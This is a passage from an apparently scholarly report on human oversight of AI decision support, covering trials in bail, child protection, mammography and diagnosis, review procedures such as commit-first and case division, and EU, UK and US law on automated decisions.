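A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, provides the most direct comparison of AI that advises with AI that decides. A judge there decides whether an arrested person can go home on a signed promise to return to court or must post cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment scores the person's risk of missing court and of committing new crimes, and a set of rules turns the scores into a recommendation. The tool assessed every case, but researchers randomised whether the judge received its report.

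Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) analysed 1,891 cases in *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* and found that the report had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) then used the trial to compare the judge alone, the judge with the recommendation, and the algorithm alone. The algorithm never decided cases by itself in Dane County, so it is not obvious how the trial can assess that arrangement.

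#### Comparing the judge with and without advice

The judge can make two kinds of mistake. She can release someone on a promise who then misses court or commits a crime, or demand cash from someone who would have done neither without it. Because of selective labels, the court's records show only the first kind.

Randomisation gets round it. The two groups of defendants are alike on average, so the same share, π, would cause trouble if released on a promise. Nobody knows π. Let $b_z$ be the share of defendants whom the judge releases on a promise and who cause trouble, and $g_z$ the share she releases who don't, with *z* equal to 1 if she sees the report and 0 if she doesn't. The defendants who would have been fine number 1 − π, so she wrongly demands cash from 1 − π − $g_z$. Her total rate of mistakes is

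$$
m_z = b_z + (1-\pi-g_z)
$$

and the effect of the report is

$$
m_1 - m_0 = (b_1-b_0) - (g_1-g_0)
$$

The unknown share cancels out, leaving only quantities the court can observe. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Without the report, the judge releases 750 on a promise, of whom 150 cause trouble and 600 don't. With it, she releases 740, of whom 135 cause trouble and 605 don't. She therefore releases 15 fewer defendants who cause trouble and denies release on a promise to five fewer who wouldn't have, although nobody can say which defendants those five are. In total, she makes 20 fewer mistakes per thousand cases with the report.

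#### Adding the algorithm

To evaluate the algorithm deciding alone, the researchers look only at cases where its recommendation differs from the judge's decision, since letting it decide would change nothing in the others. They know what it would have recommended even when the judge saw no report, because it assessed those cases too.

Suppose that among the 1,000 cases without a report, the judge released 200 people for whom the algorithm would have demanded cash. The court knows how they behaved. If 40 caused trouble, the algorithm would have corrected 40 mistakes and made 160 new ones, adding 120 overall. Suppose the judge also demanded cash from 90 people whom the algorithm would have released on a promise. Nobody knows how they would have behaved if released that way. If all 90 would have been fine, the algorithm would have avoided 90 mistakes. If all 90 would have caused trouble, it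 would have added 90. Replacing the judge with the algorithm would therefore add between 30 and 210 mistakes, so in this example the judge is better however those 90 people would have behaved.

The other half of the trial can narrow such a range. The cases where the algorithm recommends release should contain the same share of troublesome defendants in both groups. But the judge releases somewhat different defendants when she has seen the report, and their behaviour after release provides more information. The limit comes from whichever group rules out more possibilities.

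The answer also depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other. If letting a troublesome defendant go counts more than 1.75 times as much as demanding cash needlessly, the range in the example includes zero, and the trial can't show who should decide. The method also assumes that the report affects defendants only through the judge's decision, and that seeing reports in some cases doesn't change how she handles the rest. The second assumption could fail if a judge picks up the tool's approach and uses it in cases without reports. The comparison would then understate the tool's effect.

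#### What the trial found

The judge's decision matched the algorithm's recommendation in about 70% of cases without the report and about 75% with it. Despite this small effect, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no improvement in the accuracy of her decisions. The algorithm alone generally did worse than the judge, whether or not she had its advice. It tended to recommend unnecessary cash bail, more so for non-white defendants than for white ones. A language model they tested as a replacement for the judge also did worse than she did, though that model is now old.

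Angelova and colleagues found that about 90% of bail judges did worse than an algorithm, but they matched the algorithm's release rate to each judge's, so their finding doesn't necessarily conflict with this one. In Dane County, the tool recommended cash bail in more than a third of cases, while the judge imposed it in about a quarter. A tool can rank defendants well and still lead to worse decisions than a judge's if its threshold for recommending cash bail is too harsh. An institution that lets the tool decide adopts its threshold as well as its ranking, and could do better by changing the threshold.

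The report listed the factors behind the scores, such as the defendant's age and record, so the judge could see the basis of the recommendation. Because every recommendation came with this list, the trial can't separate the list's effect from the recommendation's. It does show that a recommendation with a fairly transparent basis can leave a judge's accuracy unchanged.

### Child-protection workers with a risk score

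Another way to evaluate decisions without knowing which ones were correct is to compare what happened to the people in each group. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomised whether child-protection workers at an American agency had access to an algorithm when they chose which reports of maltreatment to investigate. The trial had a sample of 4,681. Hospital records showed how many children came to harm, whether or not anyone had investigated their families.

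When workers had the algorithm, hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 29%. Disadvantaged groups benefited more, and the agency's surveillance of Black children fell. Injury admissions are a much better measure than a panel's opinion, but they are rare, so the true effect could be well below or above 29%.

In early findings from the trial, workers with the algorithm became less likely than those without it to investigate families it rated as high-risk, and more likely to investigate low-risk ones, so they didn't get these results by obeying it. Grimon and Mills report that workers became better at scrutinising information that complemented the algorithm. One reading is that workers relied on the score for what the family's past records implied and could concentrate on the new allegation. The private-information account predicts something like this, though the workers seem to have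 managed it without an explanation. Their tool, like the one at the Allegheny County hotline, gave them a score without the reasons for it.

A log of overrides could have made this trial look like a failure. In the early findings, decisions matched the scores less closely when workers had the scores than when they didn't, and an auditor might have told workers to follow the scores more.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, reports a second trial, which randomised access to a risk score across 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who saw the score alongside the usual records placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, but changed little for other children. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and racial disparities didn't detectably widen. Reports are a less reliable measure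 than hospital admissions, because a child who has moved to a foster home may be reported less often for reasons other than safety.

The two trials suggest that a score can help people who still make the final decision, whether they act on it directly or use it to choose where else to look. Neither trial compared scores shown with reasons to scores shown without them, or tested the algorithm on its own.

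### Breast screening in Sweden

In the Swedish MASAI trial, the AI had more authority. The trial randomised about 106,000 women to either Sweden's usual screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or screening in which an AI first scored the scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist then read the scans that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10.

The AI's score therefore determined how many people looked at a scan, without anyone's approval. The radiologists still decided whether to call the woman back for more tests, and the AI only advised them. The equivalent in the benefits office would be software that chooses which claims get a second officer but can never reject a claim.

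The arrangement cut the number of readings by 44%. Gommers and colleagues followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, and published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
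| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers designed the trial to show that the AI arrangement was not appreciably worse, which they defined as an interval-cancer rate no more than 20% higher. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI arrangement met this standard. The trial doesn't establish that the AI arrangement reduced interval cancers, since the difference of 11 cancers could be due to chance.

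The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% is statistically significant but somewhat overstates the AI's benefit. Randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors found 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. The AI group's extra cases must include some that would otherwise have been noticed only after two years, or never. Finding those raises the share detected at screening even if screening misses no fewer dangerous cancers. Early treatment would help some of these women, but others would be treated unnecessarily.

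Even so, radiologists found more cancers without wrongly recalling more healthy women, the pattern an institution would hope for from better discernment. The AI showed them part of the basis for its score by marking suspicious areas on the scan. But everyone in the AI group had the score, the marks and the new division of labour together, so any of these could have produced the gain. A high score might, for instance, have made the two readers look harder. Randomly assigning some radiologists in the AI group to see the score without the marks would have shown whether the marks helped.

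## Experiments that change the review instead of the explanation

The benefits office could change the officer's procedure instead of the explanation. It could require her to decide each claim before seeing the software's recommendation. The software could show her the payslips without recommending anything, or present arguments for each outcome. Or the office could send her only the claims on which the software has low confidence and let it decide the rest. Researchers have tried all four procedures, and each has produced disappointing results in at least one experiment.

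### Judging before seeing the advice

In commit-first review, the officer opens the file before she sees the software's recommendation, so "reject" can't be her starting point. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), the best-known early study of this kind of procedure, tested ways of making people think before they accept advice. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) describes two of them, in which people had to ask for the AI's recommendation or wait for it. Overreliance fell compared with ordinary explanations, but people's decisions were no better overall.

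Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested commit-first review with an AI that became less accurate during the study. They asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half the participants saw the AI's answer first. The other half gave their own answer, then saw the AI's and could change theirs. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

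Having physicians commit to a judgment before seeing the AI's answer didn't help. Accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. There were two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, so every mistake meant agreeing with it. The group that judged first therefore accepted 48% of the wrong answers, and the other group accepted 35%.

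The 12.5-point gap is uncertain. Each group had 24 people whose scores varied widely, and a simple comparison of the last block alone gives a *p* of about 0.09. Over all 40 recordings, the groups didn't differ significantly in accuracy. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that judging first does harm. But judging first is meant to protect reviewers from this kind of fault, and its failure to do so here is serious.

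Before seeing the AI's answer, the commit-first group did about as well in the last block as in the first, so the physicians hadn't become worse at listening, and fatigue is an unlikely explanation. They reached correct answers and then gave them up after seeing the AI's. Their confidence in their initial answers also fell over the experiment, faster than their trust in the AI did.

Given what the researchers had told them, giving way was not foolish. Suppose a physician expects to be right 80% of the time and believes the AI is right 96% of the time. If their errors are independent and they disagree, the odds that the AI is the one that is right are

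$$
\frac{0.96 \times 0.20}{0.04 \times 0.80} = 6
$$

or six to one. Judging first shows her that she and the AI disagree, but it doesn't show her which of them is wrong. She would have needed to notice how often they were disagreeing, and few physicians did. Only 12.5% mentioned a decline in the AI when asked an open question afterwards, and 37.5% when asked directly whether the system had changed.

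An institution could do that counting for her. If physicians are right 80% of the time, they should disagree with a 90% accurate AI on about 26% of recordings. That would rise to 80% if the AI were always wrong. If physicians recorded their first answers before seeing the AI's, the institution could detect the rise even if every physician then deferred. Schlicker and colleagues similarly suggest that hospitals and developers can spot a malfunction more easily than busy doctors can. Detecting malfunctions may be a better argument for commit-first review than any effect on the individual decision.

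The trial has some odd features. The blocks always came in the same order, and in the last one the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, so the poor results may partly reflect confusion. An AI that gets everything wrong is also rare. Other evidence supports judging first. According to Columbia DBMI's account of the dermatology study, doctors deferred more when the AI's suggestion came first. Judging first is still more work for the officer, who has to go through every claim, including those where a glance at the payslips would have been enough, but she may keep her skills for longer.

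### Evidence without a verdict

If the recommendation itself leads reviewers to worse decisions, the software could leave it out. Miller proposed this in 2023 under the name "evaluative AI". A diagnostic system would list the two or three most likely diseases and show the doctor the evidence for and against any she wanted to consider. She would use that evidence to form and test her own hypothesis.

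Kornowicz tested the part of the proposal about evidence for and against. In his experiment, 375 people in Germany each saw 20 characteristics of four individuals, such as age, education and part-time work, and estimated the probability that each individual earned more than the median income. The AI was a simple statistical model that classified 15 of the 20 individuals in the pool correctly. He scored the estimates with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the individual earned more than the median, 0 if not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

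| What people saw | Average Brier score (lower is better) | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request, as Miller proposed | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in accuracy weren't significant, but the group using Miller's design had the lowest average of the five groups and took longer than people with no AI. Only 63% of that group opened both sides of the evidence every time. People with any kind of AI help also mentioned fewer of the individual's characteristics when they described how they decided, which suggests they left some of the thinking to the AI even when it gave no verdict.

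An earlier experiment by Le and colleagues, which Kornowicz describes, had the opposite result. People judging house prices decided better with evidence for several possible answers than with a recommendation, and took no longer. They had fewer features to consider than participants in the later study and saw some of the evidence without asking for it. The two studies also had different comparison groups and numbers of decisions, so it is hard to tell which of these differences mattered.

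I suspect the word "evidence" causes some of the trouble. In Kornowicz's experiment, it meant how much each characteristic had raised or lowered the model's estimate. Participants could already see the characteristics, so they learned about the model but nothing new about the individual. For the benefits officer, the equivalent would be a note that income counted against the claimant, rather than the payslip itself.

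#### Search results and quotations

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, used evidence of the second kind. At Google DeepMind, they asked people to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were factually accurate. An AI assistant had already searched the web on each sentence, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. The researchers could show raters any part of this. They tested nine versions of this help against no help, with a separate group of raters for each, and concentrated on 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident.

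Only the version that showed the search results and quotations, without the reasoning or the verdict, clearly improved accuracy. Raters were right 73.3% of the time with it and 69.3% without help.

| | Accurate when the AI's verdict was right | Accurate when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

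Raters who saw the quotations but not the AI's verdict agreed with that verdict more often when it was right and no more often when it was wrong, which is close to the pattern that visible reasoning is supposed to produce. Adding the reasoning and the verdict raised accuracy further when the AI was right but lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out. Raters who saw only the raw search results did no better than those without help, so the benefit seems to come from having the relevant lines found for them. That fits the view that explanations help when they make an answer easier to check.

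The unaided figures are slightly inconsistent. If the AI was right on about 60% of these sentences, 71.3% and 61.5% imply an overall accuracy of about 67%, not 69.3%. The true gain could be nearer six points than four, or unaided raters may have done somewhat better on the AI's errors than the table shows, in which case the quotations didn't help on those errors at all.

The advantage also didn't last. When Jain and colleagues retested the same pool of raters after more practice, the quotations made no detectable difference, and showing the assistant's full output with its confidence now made raters less accurate than no help. An experienced officer may gain little from software that finds passages she would have found herself, and she has more to lose by deferring because her own judgement is better. Selecting evidence also influences the decision. If the software shows the two payslips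 and leaves out the dismissal letter, it steers the officer towards "reject" even without recommending it.

### Opposing arguments and critics

To help people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, researchers have proposed debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person judges. They hope each AI will expose the other's mistakes, so that a judge who knows less than either can still choose the right answer. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer.

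*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with consultancy on disputed factual claims. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate. Across the five kinds of human and AI judge, the largest advantage of debate over consultancy was 19 percentage points. AI judges without personas did about as well as the human judges, while those given human-like personas did better, with accuracy of up to 78.5%.

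Consultancy is a weak baseline, though, because a lone advocate who may be arguing for the wrong answer is a poor source of advice. The benefits office could instead show the officer an ordinary recommendation or the documents. One of Jain and colleagues' nine versions provides a more useful comparison. Raters saw two full sets of evidence and reasoning, one concluding that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. They no longer followed the AI when it was wrong, but they also didn't benefit when it was right, and they did significantly worse than raters who saw only the quotations. Some may have ignored both arguments.

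That result is expected if the two cases are equally convincing. Suppose the software is right 80% of the time. An officer who sees only "reject" can infer that rejection is probably right. If she instead sees two equally good arguments, without the software's own answer, she loses that information and has twice as much to read. Debate should help more when the advocates know things that the judge doesn't, and in the earlier experiments that Jain and colleagues review, it helped only then. It should therefore help less when the officer has the whole file, unless the file is too long to read.

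Judges may also take from a debate whatever suits the view they already hold. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives its main finding in its title. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, the researchers first gave it either well-founded or mistaken beliefs. Judges with well-founded beliefs became more accurate after a debate, by 2 or 8 percentage points depending on the set-up, and judges with mistaken beliefs became less accurate, by 5 or 9 points. Final accuracy was no better than with consultancy. An office that used a weaker model as the judge to save money would probably lose the benefit of debate.

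Reviewers can also question the AI themselves. *Confirmation bias* (2025) examined 72 cases in which people reached the right answer although the language model's initial guess was wrong. Some people got useful information by questioning the model, and sometimes the model's output supported the right answer despite its first guess. Such questioning takes skill and time, and it is hard to specify in a procedure.

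A critic is a model that looks for mistakes in another model's output. OpenAI's CriticGPT, which McAleese and colleagues described in 2024, did better than individual people, but according to Jain and colleagues, a person working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. Critics that report more real problems also tend to report more false ones.

False alarms matter most when errors are rare. With a prompt that listed the types of error, Park and colleagues' AI checkers caught 79% of omitted steps and raised false alarms on 20% of sound reasoning. If a critic did equally well on 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, it would flag about 40 of the wrong ones and 190 of the right ones. The officer would have 230 claims to reopen instead of 1,000, but about five out of six flags would be mistaken, and she might reasonably start to doubt the correct flags too.

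### Dividing the cases

All of these procedures have a person look at every case. The office could instead let the software decide the claims it is confident about and give the officer the rest, with or without the software's advice.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, worked out how to compare this division with full automation and with assistance on every case. Participants recruited through Prolific judged whether statements from Wikipedia were true or false. They could use the web and earn a bonus for accuracy. GPT-4o, without web access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers calibrated these probabilities so that, for example, about 80% of the statements given an 80% probability were true.

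Write *x* for the AI's probability. If the AI decides, it chooses the likelier answer and is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. If a person decides after seeing *x*, she is right with some probability *V*(*x*), which has to be measured. In a first experiment, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each with the AI's probability on screen, and this gave an estimate of *V* for every value of *x*. The expected accuracy of each arrangement is then an average over all cases:

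$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{full automation} &= \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{x,\,1-x\}\big] \\
\text{assistance} &= \mathbb{E}\big[V(x)\big] \\
\text{division} &= \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{x,\,1-x,\,V(x)\}\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

If the office has measured *x* and *V* correctly, division can't do worse than the other two, since it uses whichever is better in each case. In this experiment, people did better than the AI when it was unsure. When the AI's probability was 50%, following it would have been right half the time, and people were right 62% of the time. But at 81%, following the AI would have been right 81% of the time, and people were right 79% of the time. The best policy was to let the AI decide when its probability was below 33% or above 69%.

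A second experiment, with about 2,000 new participants, tried the arrangements directly.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability on every statement | 72.3% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

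Dividing the cases between the AI and people beat full automation by 1.6 percentage points and assistance by 2.6, and both differences were statistically significant. Once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability on the rest added almost nothing. When people had to decide every case, showing them only three levels of confidence worked as well as showing the exact probability.

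People lost accuracy on the confident cases mainly because they trusted themselves too much. Of the statements that participants in the first experiment called certainly false, 29% were true. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%, much as Athey and colleagues feared, but this did little harm. Professionals can have a related problem. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' average performance, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. Information about the patient that the AI lacked did help.

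Agarwal and colleagues repeated their fact-checking calculation for a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with web access. The model alone would be right on 86.4% of the statements. If people decided every statement after seeing the model's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best division of statements between people and the AI would raise it to 86.7%, with people deciding 14% of the statements, mostly ones where they were only slightly better than the AI. These predictions assume people would respond to the newer model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. They suggest that a strong AI leaves untrained reviewers with little to add on a task like this, whereas a benefits officer who can telephone the claimant has more to add.

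Jain and colleagues also divided their cases between the AI and people, and found a larger gain. The AI alone was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences. When people without help took over the 280 sentences the AI was least confident about, accuracy rose to 89.3%. When the people had the search results and quotations, it rose to 91.3%. The last two figures use the majority vote of several raters per sentence. If one person with the quotations had decided each of the 280, accuracy would have been about 89.8%. The raters with the quotations probably also had more practice than those without them. The researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain.

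### When the AI's confidence is wrong

When the AI decides the cases it is confident about and people review the rest, reviewers never see the AI's confident mistakes. In Jain and colleagues' best arrangement, the AI decided 1,638 sentences by itself and got about 92% of them right, leaving some 125 errors. The whole arrangement made about 167 errors, so about three-quarters of them were on sentences that nobody reviewed, and better explanations could not have caught them.

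That result came from confidence scores that were fairly well calibrated. If the scores are too high, the software decides claims that it should have sent to the officer. Suppose it decides 800 claims with a stated confidence of 95%, but its accuracy on them has fallen to 80%. The office expects 40 errors and gets 160, and the officer's log looks the same as before because those claims never reach her.

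In the first block of the heart-sound trial, the AI was right 90% of the time and physicians using it were right 81% of the time, so a hospital that let the AI decide would have done better. In the last block, the AI was wrong every time and the physicians were right 58% of the time. They were poor at noticing the fault, but their own hearing still limited the errors. Whether an institution should prefer division to review therefore depends a good deal on how quickly it would find out that the AI had gone wrong.

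Software that is well calibrated on average can also be wrong much more often for one group. Suppose it states 95% confidence on each of 1,000 claims, 900 from citizens and 100 from foreign nationals. If it is right on 97% of the citizens' claims and 77% of the foreign nationals', it is right on 950 overall, which matches its stated confidence. Yet almost a quarter of the foreign nationals get a wrong decision that no officer sees. The office would have to check calibration separately for each group, which requires knowing the right answers for a sample of claims from each.

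Even when the software's confidence always matches its accuracy, dividing the cases between it and a reviewer isn't guaranteed to help. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves a general result to this effect and notes that it isn't enough for one party to be very confident. In a made-up example, the software is 90% confident on half the claims and 80% confident on the other half, and its accuracy matches. The officer is always right on the first half and right 55% of the time on the second. The software alone gets 85% right and the officer alone 77.5%. If the office lets the software decide the claims where it is 90% confident and gives her the rest, only 72.5% of the decisions are right, which is worse than either alone. To divide the claims well, the office needs to know how accurate she would be on the same claims, as well as how confident the software is.

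The researchers measured this in both fact-checking experiments, and people did better than the AI on the cases that were hard for it. An office would have to measure it for its own staff, and again whenever the software or the staff changed. It could also have someone rework a random sample of the claims that the software decides alone. At an error rate of 7.6%, a sample of 200 should contain about 15 mistakes, and finding 30 would be good evidence that something had gone wrong.

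### Warnings, practice and planted errors

The easiest change is to tell reviewers that the AI can be wrong. Jain and colleagues put this warning in several places on their raters' screens, and added that the evidence might be misleading or irrelevant. Raters who saw the verdict with the reasoning still made errors by following it. Skitka's students had also been told that their aid could give faulty directions. Neither experiment had a group without the warning, so the warnings may have helped somewhat, but they were clearly not enough.

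Practice at the task itself looks more promising. The average accuracy of unaided raters on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7% between Jain and colleagues' first and last rounds. The researchers didn't assign practice at random, and weaker raters may have dropped out. Still, the rise fits the results for doctors, whose ability to decide the case themselves seemed to protect them against wrong advice.

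Planted errors let an institution measure how well its reviewers check. The institution adds some cases with recommendations it knows to be wrong, counts how many the reviewers catch, and corrects the rest before they affect anyone. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos and had experts review them. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They caught 51% of the false positives but only 40% of the false negatives, which fits other evidence that omissions are harder to spot. They seldom revised their own ratings, whether the AI was right (17% of ratings) or wrong (21%). Keeping a rating was often sensible when the AI was wrong, since an expert who rejects the AI's assessment has no reason to change her own.

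The catch rate for planted errors can also be used to estimate how many real errors got through. If officers catch 44% of the planted errors and 22 real ones, there were probably about 50 real errors, of which 28 went out to claimants. This estimate works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, and the difference between *EduPanel*'s two kinds of error shows that this condition could easily fail.

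Planting errors might also keep officers checking when the software is good. Checking is worthwhile only if more than 10% of recommendations are wrong, using the earlier figures of one minute to check an explanation, 20 minutes to work through a claim, and a wrong decision counted as equal to 30 minutes. If the software is wrong 5% of the time, the office would need to plant about six errors for every 100 real claims and treat a missed one as seriously as a real mistake. An officer who caught all six would spend two hours working through those claims. *EduPanel* planted errors to measure checking, not to encourage it, so whether officers would respond this way is still a guess.

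## How laws and developers' rules separate advice from decision

When the benefits office rejects a housing claim, the claimant's rights may depend on whether the officer or the software made the decision. European data protection law gives him more protection if the software decided alone than if the officer decided with its advice. The office therefore has a reason to call its system advisory, and a legal test is needed to establish whether it is. Most of the rules below also specify what a reviewer must be able to see or do, but none specifies how many of the software's errors she must catch.

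### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions where a contract requires such a decision, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

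Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a token gesture by a person isn't enough to escape the rule, although a literal reading of "solely" would let an office do so by having someone sign each letter. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, dealt with a harder case, in which one company gave the advice and another acted on it. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sends banks a score for how likely a person is to repay. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when it sets up, carries out or ends a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's warning that there would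 otherwise be a gap in protection. If the score counted only as preparation and the bank's refusal as the only decision, the agency could avoid Article 22.

How strongly the bank relied on the score was a question of fact. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU took the answer from the referring German court, which said that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

The legal status of advice can therefore depend on what people do with it. If officers confirm nearly every "reject", the office has a weaker claim that its system only advises, even if the officers are right to agree. A low override rate can't show whether officers are careless, but it is relevant to the Court's question of who in effect decides. The Court set no percentage, so the office can't calculate how many overrides would keep its system advisory. It is also unclear how far the ruling applies to an office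 that runs its own software, since the gap that worried the Court arose between two organisations.

The test used by the UK regulator, the ICO, fits the officer's situation better. The ICO asks whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it, or simply applies the system's result. When it looked at recruitment tools, most employers said their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that in practice they were using the tools to make decisions automatically.

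None of this assumes that people decide better than software. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a paper from the Dutch data protection authority, says that human decision-making isn't always better or more transparent. It also says that algorithms become less suitable the more a responsible decision depends on human insight, experience or intuition.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the package would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states then discussed a draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), which appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). As of March 2026, the negotiations were unfinished and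 the article kept its original wording. The UK, which has its own version of the GDPR, rewrote the article in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act allowed more automated decisions but kept a test of meaningful human involvement.

### What the claimant can find out

The GDPR deals more with what the person affected by a decision can find out than with what the reviewer sees. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked how the assessment worked, and an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to provide the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the GDPR requires, according to the CJEU's press release.

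In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the CJEU explained what that phrase means. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can tell which of her data it used and how far different data would have changed the result. A formula or a detailed account of every computing step isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand either. If the company says an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a regulator or court reviews the material and decides how much the customer should get.

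Under this standard, the benefits office might tell the claimant that the software added two payslips of €1,400 and that he would have qualified if it had counted only one. He would know at once that the second was a copy, which the officer might not know.

The words "actually applied" also require the explanation to be faithful to how the system reached its result, and a rationale written after the verdict may not be. A statement about what would have changed the result is easier to test, because the office can remove one payslip and run the claim again.

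This right is mainly for people who face automated decisions, so an office whose officers make the decisions themselves may owe the claimant less. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further by covering decisions that an organisation bases on output from most of the systems the Act lists as high-risk. A person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects and he believes it harms his health, safety or fundamental rights. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) adds that organisations must tell people when they use such a system to make or help make decisions about them. Article 86 does not require the office to say how often its officers depart from the software's recommendations, although the claimant could learn a good deal about the software's role from that.

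### A duty to be aware of automation bias

The AI Act regulates some systems that only give advice. Its high-risk list includes software that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits, whether the software makes the decision or only recommends one. The Act exempts listed systems that don't materially influence the outcome, such as those that do a narrow preparatory task, but it never exempts systems that profile people.

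Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, an overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much, particularly when it gives recommendations
- interpret the output correctly
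- ignore, override or reverse the output, or stop the system

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the competence, training and authority for the job.

The requirements that officers be competent and able to override the software are sound. An officer who can't override it can't correct it, however good its explanation, and competence seems to protect people better than explanations do. The duty about automation bias is weaker. Skitka's students knew that their aid could give false directions and still followed most of the false ones. An office could train its officers about automation bias, give them an override button and still have them confirm almost everything. Article 14 requires the means of oversight, and an auditor can check those without measuring whether officers catch errors.

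For one use, identifying people remotely from biometric data such as faces, the Act also prescribes a procedure. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Both people may still start from the system's answer. Separate verification protects against one person's lapse, but less well against a false match that would convince anyone.

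The duties on high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. The EU had separated its changes to the AI Act from those to the GDPR because the deadline was so close (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026). Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) reports that member states' representatives confirmed an agreement on 13 May. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Until then, the benefits office can use Article 14 to see what the EU expects, but the article isn't binding.

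### Three American answers

Three American states have drawn the line between advice and decision in different places.

| State | When the rules apply | What a human decision-maker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| California | The technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Know how to interpret the output, consider it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision |
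| Colorado | The output is more than a trivial factor in the decision | Review substantial information besides the output, with enough time, expertise and authority, if the company wants to show that the output didn't matter |
| Arizona | A health insurer denies a claim on grounds of medical necessity | Review the denial individually as a medical director, using independent medical judgment |

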